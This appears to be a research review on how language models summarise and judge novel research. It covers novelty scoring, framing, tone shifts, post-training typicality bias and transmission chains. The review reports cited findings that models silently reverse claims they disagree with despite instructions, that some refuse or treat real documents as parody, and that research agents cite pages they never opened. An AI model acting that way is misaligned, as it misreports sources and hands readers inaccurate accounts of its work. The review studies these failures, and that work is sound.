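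When models grade novelty on a scale, they tend to pick the middle. Schopf, Schreieder and Aizawa (2026), in *Think-Probe-Respond*, found that models mostly give 3s and 4s out of 5 and seldom get the lowest and highest grades right. Zyskind saw the same in newer models. Astra and Sonnet gave a 3 in 48 of 60 ratings of ideas that reviewers had graded 1 or 2, and none of the six current models gave a 5 to any of the 277 ideas in the main test set. Models that grade this way underrate the novelty of new ideas, but they also overrate the novelty of old ones.

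Sternlicht and colleagues also read ten cases in which related abstracts had turned a correct verdict from GPT-5.4 into a wrong one. One case is very close to rounding. The paper was about a failure in groups of AI agents that work with images, where one agent's false description spreads to the others and grows. Without the abstracts, GPT-5.4 rated the work "substantively original". With them, including one about hallucinations snowballing in vision-language models, it rated the main concept "strongly anticipated" and the multi-agent part only "somewhat new". The spread from agent to agent set the paper apart, and a reviewer had praised it as a new setting. GPT-5.4 still mentioned this difference but gave it little weight.

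The opposite happened in half of the ten cases. GPT-5.4 first dismissed a machine-written idea as a mixture of known parts, then called it novel because none of the five abstracts covered all of it. Sternlicht and colleagues also picked these cases because the abstracts had hurt its judgment. Overall, the abstracts helped. As the table shows, GPT-5.4 dismissed 67 original papers with them and 85 without them.

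People are already planning to use such verdicts at scale. Demes (2026), in *Should OpenAlex publish a novelty score?*, asks whether OpenAlex, a free catalogue of research, should adopt a tool from Forschungszentrum Jülich in Germany that scores a paper's novelty from 0 to 100. The tool uses a language model to reconstruct what the field knew from a selection of the works the paper cites, then weighs arguments for and against the paper's novelty. It won a British competition that compared each entry's scores with expert ratings the entrants had never seen, but the win does not show how often its scores are right.

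### How far this applies to summaries

Zyskind's models were asked to check the literature, not to write summaries. That request invites comparison with earlier work in a way that a plain request for a summary does not, and many summaries never mention another paper. We therefore can't use Astra's 8% to estimate how many summaries would misrepresent a new idea.

A model summarising a paper has the paper's own account of what is new, whereas Zyskind's models had only a question, with no claim to be first. That account may affect the summary. Kousha and Thelwall (2026), in *Are explicit novelty claims in research abstracts associated with higher ChatGPT scores?*, studied 99,245 articles submitted to the UK's national research assessment. ChatGPT gave higher scores to articles whose abstracts contained phrases that claim novelty, and in 30 of 34 fields the difference was larger for originality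 than for rigour or significance. Kousha and Thelwall acknowledge that those articles may really have been more original. But if the phrases themselves raise the scores, a model that reads the abstract may be less likely to make the work sound old, at least when the authors say plainly what is new.

The labels are another weak point, because Zyskind relied on reviewers to show that the questions were new, and scientists may not be good judges of novelty. In Evans (2026), *Contemporary AI lacks the imagination to diverge or negate in science*, 6,749 scientists rated machine-written ideas derived from their own papers. They favoured ideas that resembled their own and valued probable truth above novelty. This is less of a problem for Zyskind's study because a question can be open without being especially original, and separate checks found no answers to any of the 40 questions in the papers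 that Astra retrieved.

The sorting of ordinary answers is harder to trust because models did all of it. The two coders agreed on 87% of answers overall, but on only 78% of answers to the conference questions with shared lists of papers. A slightly broader definition of "open" would shrink every gap.

Some hedging is also fair. Most new work overlaps with old work, and if a published study differs from a question in one respect, "largely studied, except for this" may be the most useful answer, because it tells a researcher about the study before they start work. Zyskind's scheme would count that answer as hedged. On the ladders, answers implied some earlier study for 81% of questions with one changed part and 46% of those with two, so the models were responding at least partly to how similar the questions were to existing work.

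That defence doesn't cover the near-match claims, which were wrong about what particular papers had done. These claims are also the part of the study most relevant to summaries, because they describe one piece of research in terms of another. But Zyskind's models exaggerated how much an old paper covered, whereas a summary that rounds a new paper to an old idea leaves out what is new. For example, a model asked whether anyone has studied conflicts between an AI system's subagents might answer that the paper on mesa-optimizers nearly did. The same model might summarise a new paper on such conflicts as if it were about mesa-optimizers. Both mistakes ignore the difference between the two topics, but Zyskind measured only the first kind.

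## Do summaries change how a source frames its subject, or override what it says?

Zyskind's models misdescribed earlier papers. A model can also misdescribe the text it is summarising, by changing the text's emphasis or replacing its claims.

Pastorino and Moosavi (2025) give an example of a change in emphasis in *Frame In, Frame Out*. A person summarised a BBC article by reporting that a study had found donkey, water buffalo and goat meat in South African burgers and sausages. In a model's summary of the same article, the country had been "hit by a growing scandal" over meat products. Both summaries fit the facts, but a reader of the second starts with the idea of a scandal.

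They count a summary as framed if it presents the story through a recognisable interpretation, for example by selective emphasis, evaluative wording or assigning blame. They collected 15,499 summaries of BBC articles by 27 systems, ranging from small models such as BART to GPT-4 and early versions of Claude. They used votes from three OpenAI models to decide whether each summary was framed. To check the results, a linguist labelled 320 of the summaries, consulting a second expert when unsure.

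The voting models agreed with the experts at a Cohen's kappa of 0.61, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. By convention this is "substantial" agreement, but it still leaves many errors. The experts judged that 22% of the summaries the voting models had called framed were not, and that 16% of those they had called unframed were framed. Pastorino and Moosavi used these error rates to correct the totals. The correction assumes that the voting models err equally often on every topic and on human writing, although the experts checked only summaries written by models.

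After correction, people framed 31% of their summaries of health and science articles, the lowest rate for any topic, and about 53% of those on politics, the highest. Many of the larger models exceeded the human rate in health and science, and nearly all of them did in politics. Smaller models often framed less than people did, partly because their summaries were too poor to convey any interpretation. Models with extra training on this set of BBC summaries also framed less than the same models without it, so capable models don't inevitably frame at a high rate.

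The comparison is with a person's summary, not with the article, so a summary that reproduces the article's own view counts as framed. *Caught in the Web of Words* (2025) uses a design that can separate framing in the source from framing added by the model. It pairs abstracts that oversold the treatment in unsuccessful cancer trials with versions that did not, so a difference between a model's simplified versions can be traced to the wording of the source.

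Pastorino and Moosavi also recorded only whether a summary was framed, not how. A summary that overstated the novelty of a trial would count the same as one that understated it, so a higher rate of framing doesn't mean that the framing is more familiar. The framing in the South African example is arguably more familiar, since the model replaced the odd detail about the animals with a stock phrase from the news, but we can't tell from the labels how often that happens.

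### Changes in tone, and a preference for the beginning

In *How Much Content Do LLMs Generate That Induces Cognitive Bias in Users?*, Alessa, Lakshminarasimhan and colleagues (2025) define a change in framing more narrowly, as a summary being more positive or negative than its source. They had four models summarise 1,000 Amazon reviews of electronics and 1,000 news interviews. GPT-4o-mini then labelled each source and each summary positive, neutral or negative.

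The label changed in 14.5 to 16% of the reviews for GPT-3.5 Turbo and two Llama models, and in 34.5% for Phi-3-mini, a small Microsoft model. It changed in 22 to 26% of the interviews across all four models.

Some of these changes are probably mistakes by GPT-4o-mini, whose labels matched the customers' star ratings for 92% of the 500 reviews checked. If its mistakes on a review and on the summary were unrelated, the two labels would differ in about 15% of pairs even if no summary changed the tone. Three of the four models have about that rate. Its mistakes on two texts about the same product are probably somewhat related, so they probably cause fewer differences than this estimate. Still, in one of the paper's examples, a disappointed customer is returning a tablet, and GPT-4o-mini labeled the review neutral and the summary negative, although both mention the return.

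The most common change in the reviews was from positive to neutral. In the interviews, models turned negative sources neutral in 9 to 13% of cases and neutral sources negative in 7 to 9%. These changes in tone don't show whether a summary made its subject seem more familiar, because an unusual idea and a well-known one can have the same tone.

Alessa and colleagues also measured whether summaries favour the start of a text. They cut each source into three equal parts and used a language model to score how similar in meaning each part was to the summary, up to a maximum of 1. They counted a summary as biased if the beginning scored more than 0.05 higher than the middle. Between 4 and 8% of summaries were biased by this measure, depending on the model and the type of source. The average differences were small. For Llama 3 8B on the reviews, the beginning scored 0.855 and the middle 0.837. It's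 hard to call these differences a fault without human summaries for comparison, since people often put their main point first.

Favoring the beginning of a research paper could help a summary as well as harm it, because the new contribution is usually in the abstract, while the limitations tend to come near the end. All four models in the study were already old or small when it appeared, so current models may behave differently.

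### When a model disagrees with the document

A summary can also contradict its source. In *Emergent Unfaithfulness*, Zahraei, Singh and colleagues (2026) tested how often this happens when a document contains a claim that the model has learned to reject.

They built 940 pairs of short documents, each presenting a claim as the conclusion of a large study by several institutions. The documents in a pair are identical except for the claim, so only the claim can explain a difference between their summaries. In one pair, the first document concludes that infants should sleep on their backs and the second that they should sleep on their stomachs. Other pairs concern scientific misinformation, social stereotypes, simple facts, mathematics, and contested questions in politics, history and science.

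The 22 models included several versions of the same model from different stages of training. Most were open models with 7 to 70 billion parameters. The best known were Claude Sonnet 4.6, GPT-4o and DeepSeek-V3. Each model summarised every document in one sentence, and another model sorted the summaries into eight types. On a sample of 100 summaries, the sorting model always agreed with the majority of five human annotators about whether a summary was faithful.

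These are the results for the documents with claims the models reject, for GPT-4o and for a version of Tulu-3 70B, an open model:

| What the summary did with the claim | GPT-4o (%) | Tulu-3 70B (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Reported it as written | 78.4 | 65.5 |
| Reported it and added a separate note of disagreement | 0.2 | 0.0 |
| Softened it, such as by changing "confirmed" to "claims" | 6.0 | 3.6 |
| Inserted a verdict, such as "falsely" | 5.2 | 5.0 |
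| Reported it, then corrected it | 1.5 | 1.9 |
| Treated the document as fiction, satire or a hypothetical | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Refused to summarise | 0.5 | 0.0 |
| Stated the opposite without any sign of a change | 8.2 | 23.9 |

Zahraei and colleagues count the first two types as faithful. When the documents made claims the models accept, at least 94% of every model's summaries were faithful. Every model's rate was 4 to 32 percentage points lower when the documents made claims that the model rejects. Larger models tended to do worse than smaller ones from the same family. For example, the rate dropped by 7 points for Llama 3.1 8B and 26 for Llama 3.1 70B.

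Claude Sonnet 4.6 had the largest drop, from 99% to 67%, but more than half of its failures were refusals, which a reader can see. A summary that silently reverses its source is much worse for the reader. One document claimed that nuclear radiation always causes immediate death at any dose. GPT-4o's summary said that researchers had found evidence "refuting" this, even though its instructions were to report only what the document stated.

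The scheme has no type for omission. It counts a summary as faithful if the claim appears at full strength, even if the summary leaves out details that the instructions treat as peripheral, such as the study's methods. The claims are also single, simple statements, so a summary could hardly keep only half of one. The main claim of an alignment paper may have several parts, and the scheme wasn't designed to catch a summary that reports the familiar part accurately and drops the rest.

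It is also strict about softening, and counts even "According to the document" as a failure, although many careful writers would use that phrase for a surprising claim. This strictness matters most in a second test, in which seven models summarised 328 real Reddit posts containing health misinformation. Between 37 and 46% of the ordinary summaries were unfaithful, mostly because they softened the claim. Silent reversals almost disappeared, occurring in 2 of 4,592 responses.

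The high rate of reversals may therefore depend on the artificial documents. Zahraei and colleagues suggest that informal posts assert their claims less forcefully, so models soften the claims instead of reversing them. The documents are also implausible, since researchers don't run large international studies to confirm the value of an integral. When Claude had to reason before summarising, it often decided that the document was a parody or a thought experiment, and it faithfully summarised only 42% even of the documents whose claims it accepted. Zahraei and colleagues think Claude had become suspicious of correct claims too, but it may also have noticed that the documents were unlike real research.

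### What changed during post-training

The developers of Tulu-3 and OLMo-3 released versions of these models from several stages of post-training, so Zahraei and colleagues could see when the problem grew. In the first stage, a model learns to imitate example answers. In the second, called direct preference optimisation, it learns from pairs of answers to make the preferred one more likely. For Tulu-3 70B, the difference in faithfulness between accepted and rejected claims was 4 points after the first stage and 31 after the second. The difference also grew at the second stage in the other three models they traced, and a final round of training did little to reverse it.

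The failures also became harder to see. On misinformation and stereotypes, Tulu-3 70B silently reversed 6% of the rejected claims before preference training and 47% afterwards, while softening rose only from 2% to 5%.

Zahraei and colleagues propose that the preference data taught models to treat a faithful summary of an objectionable document as the worse answer. To test this, they trained a smaller model with and without the safety-related data. They call safety training a primary driver of the difference, but leaving out the data only reduced the difference from 40 points to 33 on misinformation and stereotypes, and increased it from 21 to 25 on facts and mathematics. They also say they cannot separate the effect of the training method from that of the preferences it used.

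Tulu-3's reward model, which predicts how highly people would rate an answer, provides a more direct measure of those preferences. It usually scored faithful answers above unfaithful ones, but when the document contained a false factual claim, such as the Sun orbiting the Earth, it scored the faithful answer higher in only 23% of pairs. These claims are harmless, so the reward model seems to score true statements about the world above accurate reports of the document.

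### False claims, surprising claims and new ones

A model can often summarise a document correctly without relying on it much, because what it learned in training supports the same conclusion. Documents that contradict common belief are the hardest for a model to summarise, because what it learned no longer helps. Readers will also find it hard to notice when a summary has altered such a document's claims, since the altered version will match what they expected.

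Researchers test whether a model follows its source by giving it documents with false details. *FIDES* (2026), for example, tests answers to questions about passages in which names have been swapped for plausible but wrong ones. The model always receives the passage, so a failed search can't explain an answer that uses the original name, and the answer must have come from memory.

But most of the claims in these tests are false, and overriding a false claim misleads readers less than overriding a true discovery. If a study claims that any dose of radiation kills immediately and a summary says the study refuted that idea, readers are misled about the study but not about radiation. If a summary reverses a true discovery in the same way, readers are misled about the subject too. A model can't always tell from the document alone whether a claim is false or new. *Emergent Unfaithfulness* includes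 a document announcing a proof that P equals NP, which would mean that any problem whose solutions are quick to check is also quick to solve. The question is still open, but if someone did prove it, an accurate report would look much the same to a model trained before the proof.

*Thinking Fast, Thinking Wrong* (2026) tests how well models reason about the effects of policies, and shows that they can also struggle with true findings when these are counter-intuitive. One case comes from a famous experiment in which daycare centres began to fine parents for arriving late, and more parents arrived late. Models got this case right only 39% of the time. How often other researchers had cited a finding made no significant difference to accuracy, so models can get even a well-known result wrong when it conflicts with a strong intuition. Telling models to reason step by step helped, but less so when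 the result was counter-intuitive. This was a test of reasoning, though, and a model given the paper to read may do better.

A document with invented facts that don't conflict with what a model knows resembles a new idea more than a document with false facts does. *MemoReason* (2026) pairs factual documents with fictitious ones built from the same templates, with the same structure and questions. Models did worse on the fictitious versions, which suggests that they lose accuracy when they have no relevant memory to draw on, even without such a conflict. This test also used questions and answers, so it doesn't show what a summary would leave out.

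The most relevant result for alignment research in *Emergent Unfaithfulness* may be that models reported both sides of contested questions about equally faithfully. The 102 pairs on open scientific questions include one on whether neuroscience alone can explain consciousness. Many claims in alignment are just as unsettled, so models may be unlikely to override them. But both sides of each pair are well-known positions, so the result doesn't show how faithfully models would report a third position that resembles one of them.

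A paper can introduce a new idea without contradicting an old one. For example, a paper on conflicts between subagents can be consistent with everything in the paper on mesa-optimizers. A model summarising the subagents paper would then have nothing to correct, but could still leave out the conflicts.

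## Why would a language model drift toward the familiar reading?

A model summarising a paper on conflicts between subagents could leave out the conflicts for at least three reasons. What the model learned in training may outweigh what the paper says. The people who rate answers during post-training may prefer familiar text, which teaches the model to write it. Training a model to be helpful and readable may also teach it to replace new terms with well-known labels. More than one of these explanations could be right, but no one appears to have tested any of them on alignment papers. The evidence comes mostly from riddles, short stories and questions about facts.

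### When expectations outweigh the text

A prior is what a reader expects before looking at the text. Suppose a paper could be about a familiar idea or an unfamiliar one, and a reader gives the unfamiliar reading a prior probability of 0.1, because most papers of this kind turn out to be about the familiar idea. Suppose also that any one passage points to the right reading 80% of the time. After one passage that points to the unfamiliar reading, Bayes' rule gives that reading a probability of

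> (0.1 × 0.8) / (0.1 × 0.8 + 0.9 × 0.2) = 0.08 / 0.26 ≈ 0.31

Of the papers that give this evidence, 69% are about the familiar idea. The familiar reading is therefore still more than twice as likely, even though the only evidence so far is against it, and the reader isn't making a mistake by favoring it. But a summary usually presents one reading, so a writer who always picks the likelier one will misdescribe the other 31% of these papers.

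More passages change this quickly. The unfamiliar reading starts at odds of 1 to 9, and each independent passage that supports it multiplies the odds by 0.8/0.2, or 4. If the passages are vaguer and point to the right reading only 60% of the time, each supporting passage multiplies the odds by 1.5.

| Passages supporting the unfamiliar reading | Its probability if passages are right 80% of the time | Its probability if passages are right 60% of the time |
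|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| 1 | 0.31 | 0.14 |
| 2 | 0.64 | 0.20 |
| 3 | 0.88 | 0.27 |
| 4 | 0.97 | 0.36 |

Two clear passages are enough to make the unfamiliar reading more likely, but it takes six vague ones. A full paper may therefore prevent the familiar reading better than an abstract, which may have room for only one sentence that sets the new idea apart. The paper can add a definition, an example and an experiment. The passages have to be independent, though. If the introduction and conclusion repeat an ambiguous sentence from the abstract, the reader learns nothing new. A passage that points to the familiar idea, as a related work section might, cancels one that points away from it.

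Language models may not revise their beliefs this way. A Bayesian reader can't expect the next passage to move them in either direction on average. In the example, a first passage has a 26% chance of raising the probability from 0.1 to 0.31 and a 74% chance of lowering it to about 0.03, which averages to the original 0.1. *Martingale Score* (2025) uses departures from this rule to measure "belief entrenchment", a systematic tendency to revise beliefs toward the view one already favors, whatever the evidence. A model with this tendency would gain less from a long paper than the table suggests.

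Evidence can also change a model's estimates less than one might expect. *Do Language Models Know What Compelling Scientific Evidence Looks Like?* (2026) tested models by showing them up to 16 pieces of evidence about a scientific hypothesis. On average, seeing all 16 pieces multiplied the odds that a model gave the true outcome by about 2.7 for Qwen3, which changed its estimates most, and by about 1.4 for Claude Opus 5, which changed them least. In the example above, a single clear passage multiplies the odds by 4. The result doesn't show that the models ignored what they read, because the evidence may have been weak enough to justify only a small change.

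More direct evidence comes from texts that contradict what a model has learned. In *Task Matters*, Sun, Bai and Dredze (2025) first established what each model believed about a question by asking it in several ways and keeping only consistent answers. They then gave the model a passage and told it to answer from the passage alone. GPT-5.2 scored about 31 points lower when the passage implausibly contradicted its belief than when the passage agreed. The implausible passages could be very silly, such as one that said a dance party had made the grooves on a moon of Mars.

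Another test by Sun and colleagues provides evidence against this drift. When they told GPT-5.2 to ignore the passage and rely on its own knowledge, it scored 89% if the passage agreed with that knowledge, 72% if the passage contradicted it implausibly and only 34% if the contradiction was plausible. A plausible text can therefore outweigh what a model has learned, even when the model is told to ignore the text, and most new ideas in alignment papers are at least plausible. Contradictions also made little difference when the model only had to copy out the sentence containing the answer. Summarising requires more than copying, so contradictions probably affect it more.

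Models are also less likely to follow a text that contradicts a well-known fact. In *Three Regimes of Context-Parametric Conflict* (2026), the odds that a model followed a contradictory text fell by 31 to 40% for each one-unit rise in the logarithm of the fact's popularity. A Llama model followed the text 85% of the time when its certainty about the fact was lowest and 54% when it was highest. This applies when the model's stored answer competes with the text, for example because the model had to state that answer before reading. A paper that discusses mesa-optimizers before introducing its own idea might have a similar effect, but nobody has tested that.

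### Altered riddles

A new idea doesn't have to contradict an old one, so altered puzzles are a closer comparison. In *The Riddle Riddle*, Fascendini, McGregor and colleagues (2026) took 30 well-known riddles and changed a few words in each to remove the trick. In one original, a cowboy arrives in town on Friday, stays three days and leaves on Friday, which is possible because his horse is named Friday. In the altered version he leaves on Monday, so there is nothing to explain.

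Nine models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6, solved 85% of the original riddles and 51% of the altered versions. A hundred people solved 51% of the originals and 81% of the altered versions. In 91% of their errors on the altered riddles, the models had looked for a trick that wasn't there. The more closely a model had memorised a riddle, the more likely it was to solve the original and the less likely to solve the altered version. The riddles are only a few sentences long, but the models still answered as if they were reading the better-known version.

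The riddles may exaggerate the problem. They end with questions such as "How is this possible?", which invite a clever answer, and the models answered without extended reasoning. Even so, Gemini 3.1 Pro answered most of the altered riddles correctly. But *PHANTOM RECALL* (2025) reports the same kind of failure in eleven models on altered versions of 25 logic puzzles. In *Frontier LLMs Still Struggle with Simple Reasoning Tasks* (2025), models that reason at length gave the original puzzle's solution about a fifth of the time when the altered puzzle was much easier. All the models did better when the researchers moved the easy puzzle to a different setting, so the familiar wording must have caused many of the errors.

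Expectations can't explain everything. In *Language Models Make New Research Sound Old*, models usually judged correctly that a question was open when they had to answer yes or no, but their ordinary answers obscured this. If their expectations had outweighed the evidence, both answers should have been wrong. Memory does play a part, since papers that a model remembered affected its answers even when they were missing from its list. But more capable models still had larger reporting gaps after Zyskind accounted for how many papers each model remembered. Something must also go wrong between judging and writing, and post-training is an obvious place to look because it shapes how a model writes its answers.

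### What raters prefer

Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Verbalized Sampling*, propose that people who rate answers favour typical text, a tendency they call typicality bias. They base this on psychological research showing that people like what they have seen before and tend to judge text that is easy to process as truer and better. They model the reward for an answer y to a prompt x as

> r(x, y) = r_true(x, y) + α log π_ref(y | x) + noise

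Here r_true is how well the answer does its job, π_ref is the probability that the base model (the model before post-training) gives the answer, and α is how much raters care about typicality. If α is above zero, raters score the more typical of two equally good answers higher.

Zhang and colleagues tested this on a dataset in which people had rated answers separately for correctness and overall helpfulness. They compared 6,874 pairs of answers to the same prompt with the same correctness rating. Raters tended to find the more typical answer more helpful, and α was 0.57 or 0.65, depending on which of two base models measured typicality.

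Reinforcement learning from human feedback looks for answers with a high reward, but a penalty, with strength β, keeps the model close to the base model. The best solution to this trade-off is

> π*(y | x) ∝ π_ref(y | x)^γ × exp(r_true(x, y) / β), where γ = 1 + α/β

If two answers are equally good, the last factor is the same for both and cancels. Post-training then raises the base model's probabilities to the power γ, which is above 1 whenever α is above zero. Suppose a base model assigns a probability of 0.7 to a summary that uses the familiar idea and 0.3 to one that keeps the new idea. If γ is 2, these become 0.49 and 0.09, or about 0.84 and 0.16 after dividing by their sum. The 2 is only an illustration, because the actual power depends on β and the researchers estimated α from the average probability per token (a word or part of a word), not from the probability of a whole answer.

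One of the two summaries is worse because it loses the paper's main point. A rater who knows the paper would reward the accurate one, and a large enough reward would outweigh the bias. In this example, the accurate summary needs a reward advantage of 0.85β to match the other without typicality bias, and 1.7β with it. But a rater who hasn't read the paper closely sees two fluent summaries and has no reason to prefer the accurate one.

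The formula can also favor the accurate summary. If the base model gives that summary a probability of 0.7, post-training raises it to 0.84. Typicality bias only makes the base model's usual choice more common, so it can't make a model favor the familiar summary unless something else, such as the prior, has already made that summary the usual one.

It's also unclear how much of α reflects a preference for familiar text rather than for clarity. One of two equally correct answers can be much clearer, and clear text is often more typical. Nik Khah and Bahreini (2026), in *Is the Judge Its Twin?*, had a similar problem producing stories that differed in predictability but not in quality. Several of the less predictable stories contained contradictions, and the researchers, reading without knowing which was which, preferred the more predictable story in six of eight pairs.

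### What post-training does to variety

The main part of that study followed two families of small open models, OLMo-2 and Zephyr, through post-training. When scored by a model from the other family, stories from later stages of training were less surprising than the base model's stories, by 7 to 9% per token for OLMo-2 and 24 to 25% for Zephyr. Almost all of this change came when the models were trained to imitate example answers, before they were trained on preferences.

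Nik Khah and Bahreini also had each version of the models judge which of two stories was better. The preference for the more predictable story never grew by as much as one percentage point during post-training, and they put the upper limit on that growth at about five points for the pairs that differed most. If preference training had taught the models to prefer familiar text in general, the effect should have appeared here. The test used ten story prompts and no human raters, so it doesn't contradict the estimate of α. But it gives some reason to doubt that a model's writing becomes more predictable because the model has come to prefer predictable writing.

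In *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?*, Karouzos, Tan and Aletras (2026) took versions of Olmo 3 from different stages of training, generated 16 answers to each prompt, and measured how much the answers differed in meaning. The prompts covered 15 tasks, three of them summarisation. The "Think" version, which learned to reason by imitating two other models, lost 62% of the base model's variety at the imitation stage and another 4% at the preference stage. The "Instruct" version, which learned from a wider range of sources, lost 38% and then 23%. Versions that skipped both stages and went straight to reinforcement learning kept 93% on average.

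Raters' preferences can't directly explain what happens at the imitation stage, because the model isn't learning from ratings, though they may have an indirect effect if the models it imitates learned from ratings. The choice of examples also matters. Mozo Quesada, Gálvez Rojas and López Valverde (2026), in *Character-Name Concentration in LLM Fiction*, cite a study that traced one open model's habit of writing about a lighthouse and a man called Elias to 3,053 stories in its post-training data. *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* (2026) reports that imitation can either reduce or increase the variety of a model's output, depending on the model and the data.

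A loss of variety can be good. In comparisons judged by another model, Olmo 3's summaries of news articles won 26 to 48% of the time before post-training and 83 to 95% afterwards. If all 16 summaries of a paper keep its distinguishing claim, they will score low on variety even though none of them replaces that claim with a more familiar one. Low variety is harmful when the model converges on a wrong answer. On TruthfulQA, a set of questions designed around common misconceptions, taking the most common of 16 answers was less accurate than taking a single answer, because the models had converged on the misconception.

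Murthy, Ullman and Hu (2025), in *Alignment Reduces Conceptual Diversity of Language Models*, an article from Harvard's Kempner Institute, studied concepts instead of prose. They used ten open models to simulate groups of people matching words with colours or judging, for example, whether a finch is more like a whale or a penguin. No model's simulated group varied as much as real people do. Versions trained on human or AI preferences varied no more than versions without that training, except for the Gemma models in one set-up. Judging which concepts are alike is closer than story writing to rounding a new idea off to a familiar one. But a group can agree that two things are alike and still tell them apart, so these results don't show that post-training makes a model confuse a new idea with an old one.

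### Known labels are easier to read

Developers train assistants to be helpful, and a helpful summary is usually one its reader can follow. A researcher who knows the word "mesa-optimizer" will find a summary that uses it easier to follow than one that defines a new term. Some users explicitly ask for familiar wording. A prompt for lay summaries in *Summarization is Not Dead Yet* (2026) tells the model to "Replace specialized terminology with plain-language equivalents wherever possible". It also asks for a brief definition of any specialised term the model cannot avoid, but that would keep a new term in the summary only if the model recognised that no familiar one could replace it.

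Training for readability could plausibly make models replace new terms with known ones, but this explanation has the least evidence. No study appears to have measured whether it happens, and the related results are mixed.

Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (2025), in *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*, rewrote answers to exaggerate one feature at a time, then compared people's choices with those of reward models. The reward models preferred vague answers more than people did, and on the pairs that tested vagueness, they disagreed with the majority of people more than half the time. A vague summary could easily lead readers to mistake a new idea for a familiar one. For example, "Training can produce goals that developers did not intend" describes both mesa-optimizers and conflicting subagents, and a reader will probably think of the one they know.

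But the reward models also preferred jargon more than people did, which doesn't fit a bias toward plain language. It might fit a bias toward established labels, since some of those, such as "mesa-optimizer", are jargon too. Bharadwaj and colleagues' test can't show whether the models have that bias, because it compared technical terms with everyday ones, not new terms with old ones.

Models also often keep an author's wording. *Not too long do read* (2025) measures how many phrases in one-line summaries of papers do not appear in the abstract. Gemma 3 and DeepSeek-R1 copied more than Llama 4 and gpt-oss did, and human researchers used more of their own wording than the models did. A model that copies is less likely to replace a new term with an old one, but it can still copy only the familiar part of a finding.

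Telling a model to be helpful seems to make little difference. Zahraei and colleagues tested models with and without a prompt describing them as helpful assistants. For almost all the models, the gap in faithfulness between claims they accept and claims they reject changed by five points or less. This is only weak evidence against the readability explanation, because the models had already learned to be helpful in training.

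### How to tell the explanations apart

Researchers could compare a base model with its post-trained versions. For each paper, they would write two summaries of equal length, one that keeps the paper's distinguishing claim and one that describes the familiar idea it resembles, and record the probability each model assigns to each summary. Base models follow instructions badly, and this method doesn't require them to.

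If the prior is responsible, the base model should already favour the familiar summary, especially when the paper resembles a famous idea. This preference should be weaker when the model has the full paper instead of the abstract, or when researchers replace the paper's familiar vocabulary with invented words, a change similar to moving the puzzles to a new setting.

Typicality bias and readability should both show up as changes during post-training, but the changes should differ. Typicality bias exaggerates whatever the base model favours, whereas a preference for known labels pushes every paper toward the familiar summary. The table compares typicality bias at power 2 with a preference that doubles the odds of the familiar summary:

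| Probability of the familiar summary in the base model | With typicality bias | With a preference for known labels |
|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | 0.84 | 0.82 |
| 0.3 | 0.16 | 0.46 |

Typicality bias and a preference for known labels are almost impossible to tell apart on papers that the base model gets wrong. The test therefore needs papers that the base model usually gets right, where typicality bias makes summaries more accurate and a preference for known labels makes them less accurate. It would also help to ask for one summary for specialists and another for lay readers. If the model favours known labels because they are easier to read, it should do so more strongly in the lay version.

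The researchers should also ask each post-trained model directly whether the paper reports a conflict between goals. If a model answers yes but omits the conflict from its summary, it found the new idea in the text despite its expectations, and the omission more likely comes from how it learned to write.

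## What happens when summaries are made from other summaries?

Suppose an automated newsletter summarises a paper on conflicts between subagents but leaves out the conflicts. A researcher then asks a chatbot what is new in alignment, and the chatbot summarises the newsletter. Its summary may include everything in the newsletter and still make the paper sound like one about mesa-optimizers. The chatbot can learn about the conflicts only by opening the paper, but Singha Roy and colleagues found that research agents often cite pages they haven't opened.

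An AI digest can draw on an abstract, a news item or another digest, and a later model may summarise that digest. In *Lost Before Translation*, Ghafouri and Ferrara (2026) describe news reports that one model condenses, a second rewrites and a third adapts for another audience, so that the reader sees only the last version. Nobody seems to have counted how many accounts of research are produced this way, but psychologists have long studied the human equivalent with transmission chains, in which each participant retells the previous participant's version.

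### Retelling among people

In *Experiments on Remembering*, a chapter of his 1932 book *Remembering*, the psychologist Frederic Bartlett described a method in which one person read a story and wrote it down from memory, the next person did the same with that version, and so on. His best-known story was "The War of the Ghosts", a Native American tale that his English participants found strange. In their retellings, canoes became boats and seal hunting became fishing. Dallinger's *Bartlett (1932), stories*, a guide to a software version of the experiment, describes how stories generally took on features of the reteller's own culture.

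Many psychologists credit Bartlett with showing that memory always distorts. Ost and Costall argue in *Misremembering Bartlett* that his experiments don't support such a broad conclusion, and that he also recorded some impressively accurate recall. In a later experiment, people passed on a well-known urban myth, the Vanishing Hitchhiker, more accurately over five retellings than "The War of the Ghosts", and did better when writing for a strict audience. So how much a chain distorts a story depends on how familiar the story is and on what the retellers think they have to preserve.

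### A chain of ideal readers

Even people who reason perfectly can lose an unfamiliar idea this way. Griffiths and Kalish (2007), in *Language Evolution by Iterated Learning With Bayesian Agents*, studied chains of learners who all follow Bayes' rule. They wanted to explain how languages change as each generation learns from the last, but their mathematics applies to any set of competing ideas.

In the model, each person learns only from one predecessor's message. Everyone has the same prior and knows how reliable the messages are. After reading the message, each person adopts an idea by sampling from their beliefs, so someone who gives an idea a probability of 31% adopts it 31% of the time. They then write a message based on that idea.

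Under these assumptions, the chance that someone far down the chain holds an idea equals the idea's prior probability, regardless of what the first person knew.

To see this happen, take the earlier example, in which the new idea has a prior of 0.1 and messages are right 80% of the time. A single message then moves the new idea's probability to 0.308 or 0.027, depending on which idea it points to. If the first writer holds the new idea, the chance that the next reader adopts it is

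> 0.8 × 0.308 + 0.2 × 0.027 ≈ 0.25

If the writer holds the familiar idea, the chance is 0.2 × 0.308 + 0.8 × 0.027, or about 0.08. The second reader learns from someone who holds the new idea with a probability of about 0.25, which gives

> 0.252 × 0.252 + 0.748 × 0.083 ≈ 0.13

The table continues the chain. It also shows what happens if the first writer holds the familiar idea, and if messages are right 99% of the time.

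| Reader | New idea first, messages 80% right | Familiar idea first, messages 80% right | New idea first, messages 99% right |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 0.25 | 0.08 | 0.91 |
| Second | 0.13 | 0.10 | 0.82 |
| Third | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.75 |
| Tenth | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.40 |

By the third reader, the first two columns match to two decimal places. One reader in ten still holds the new idea, but about as many would have held it if the chain had begun with the familiar idea, so the messages no longer carry useful information about the source. Clearer messages delay this loss but don't prevent it.

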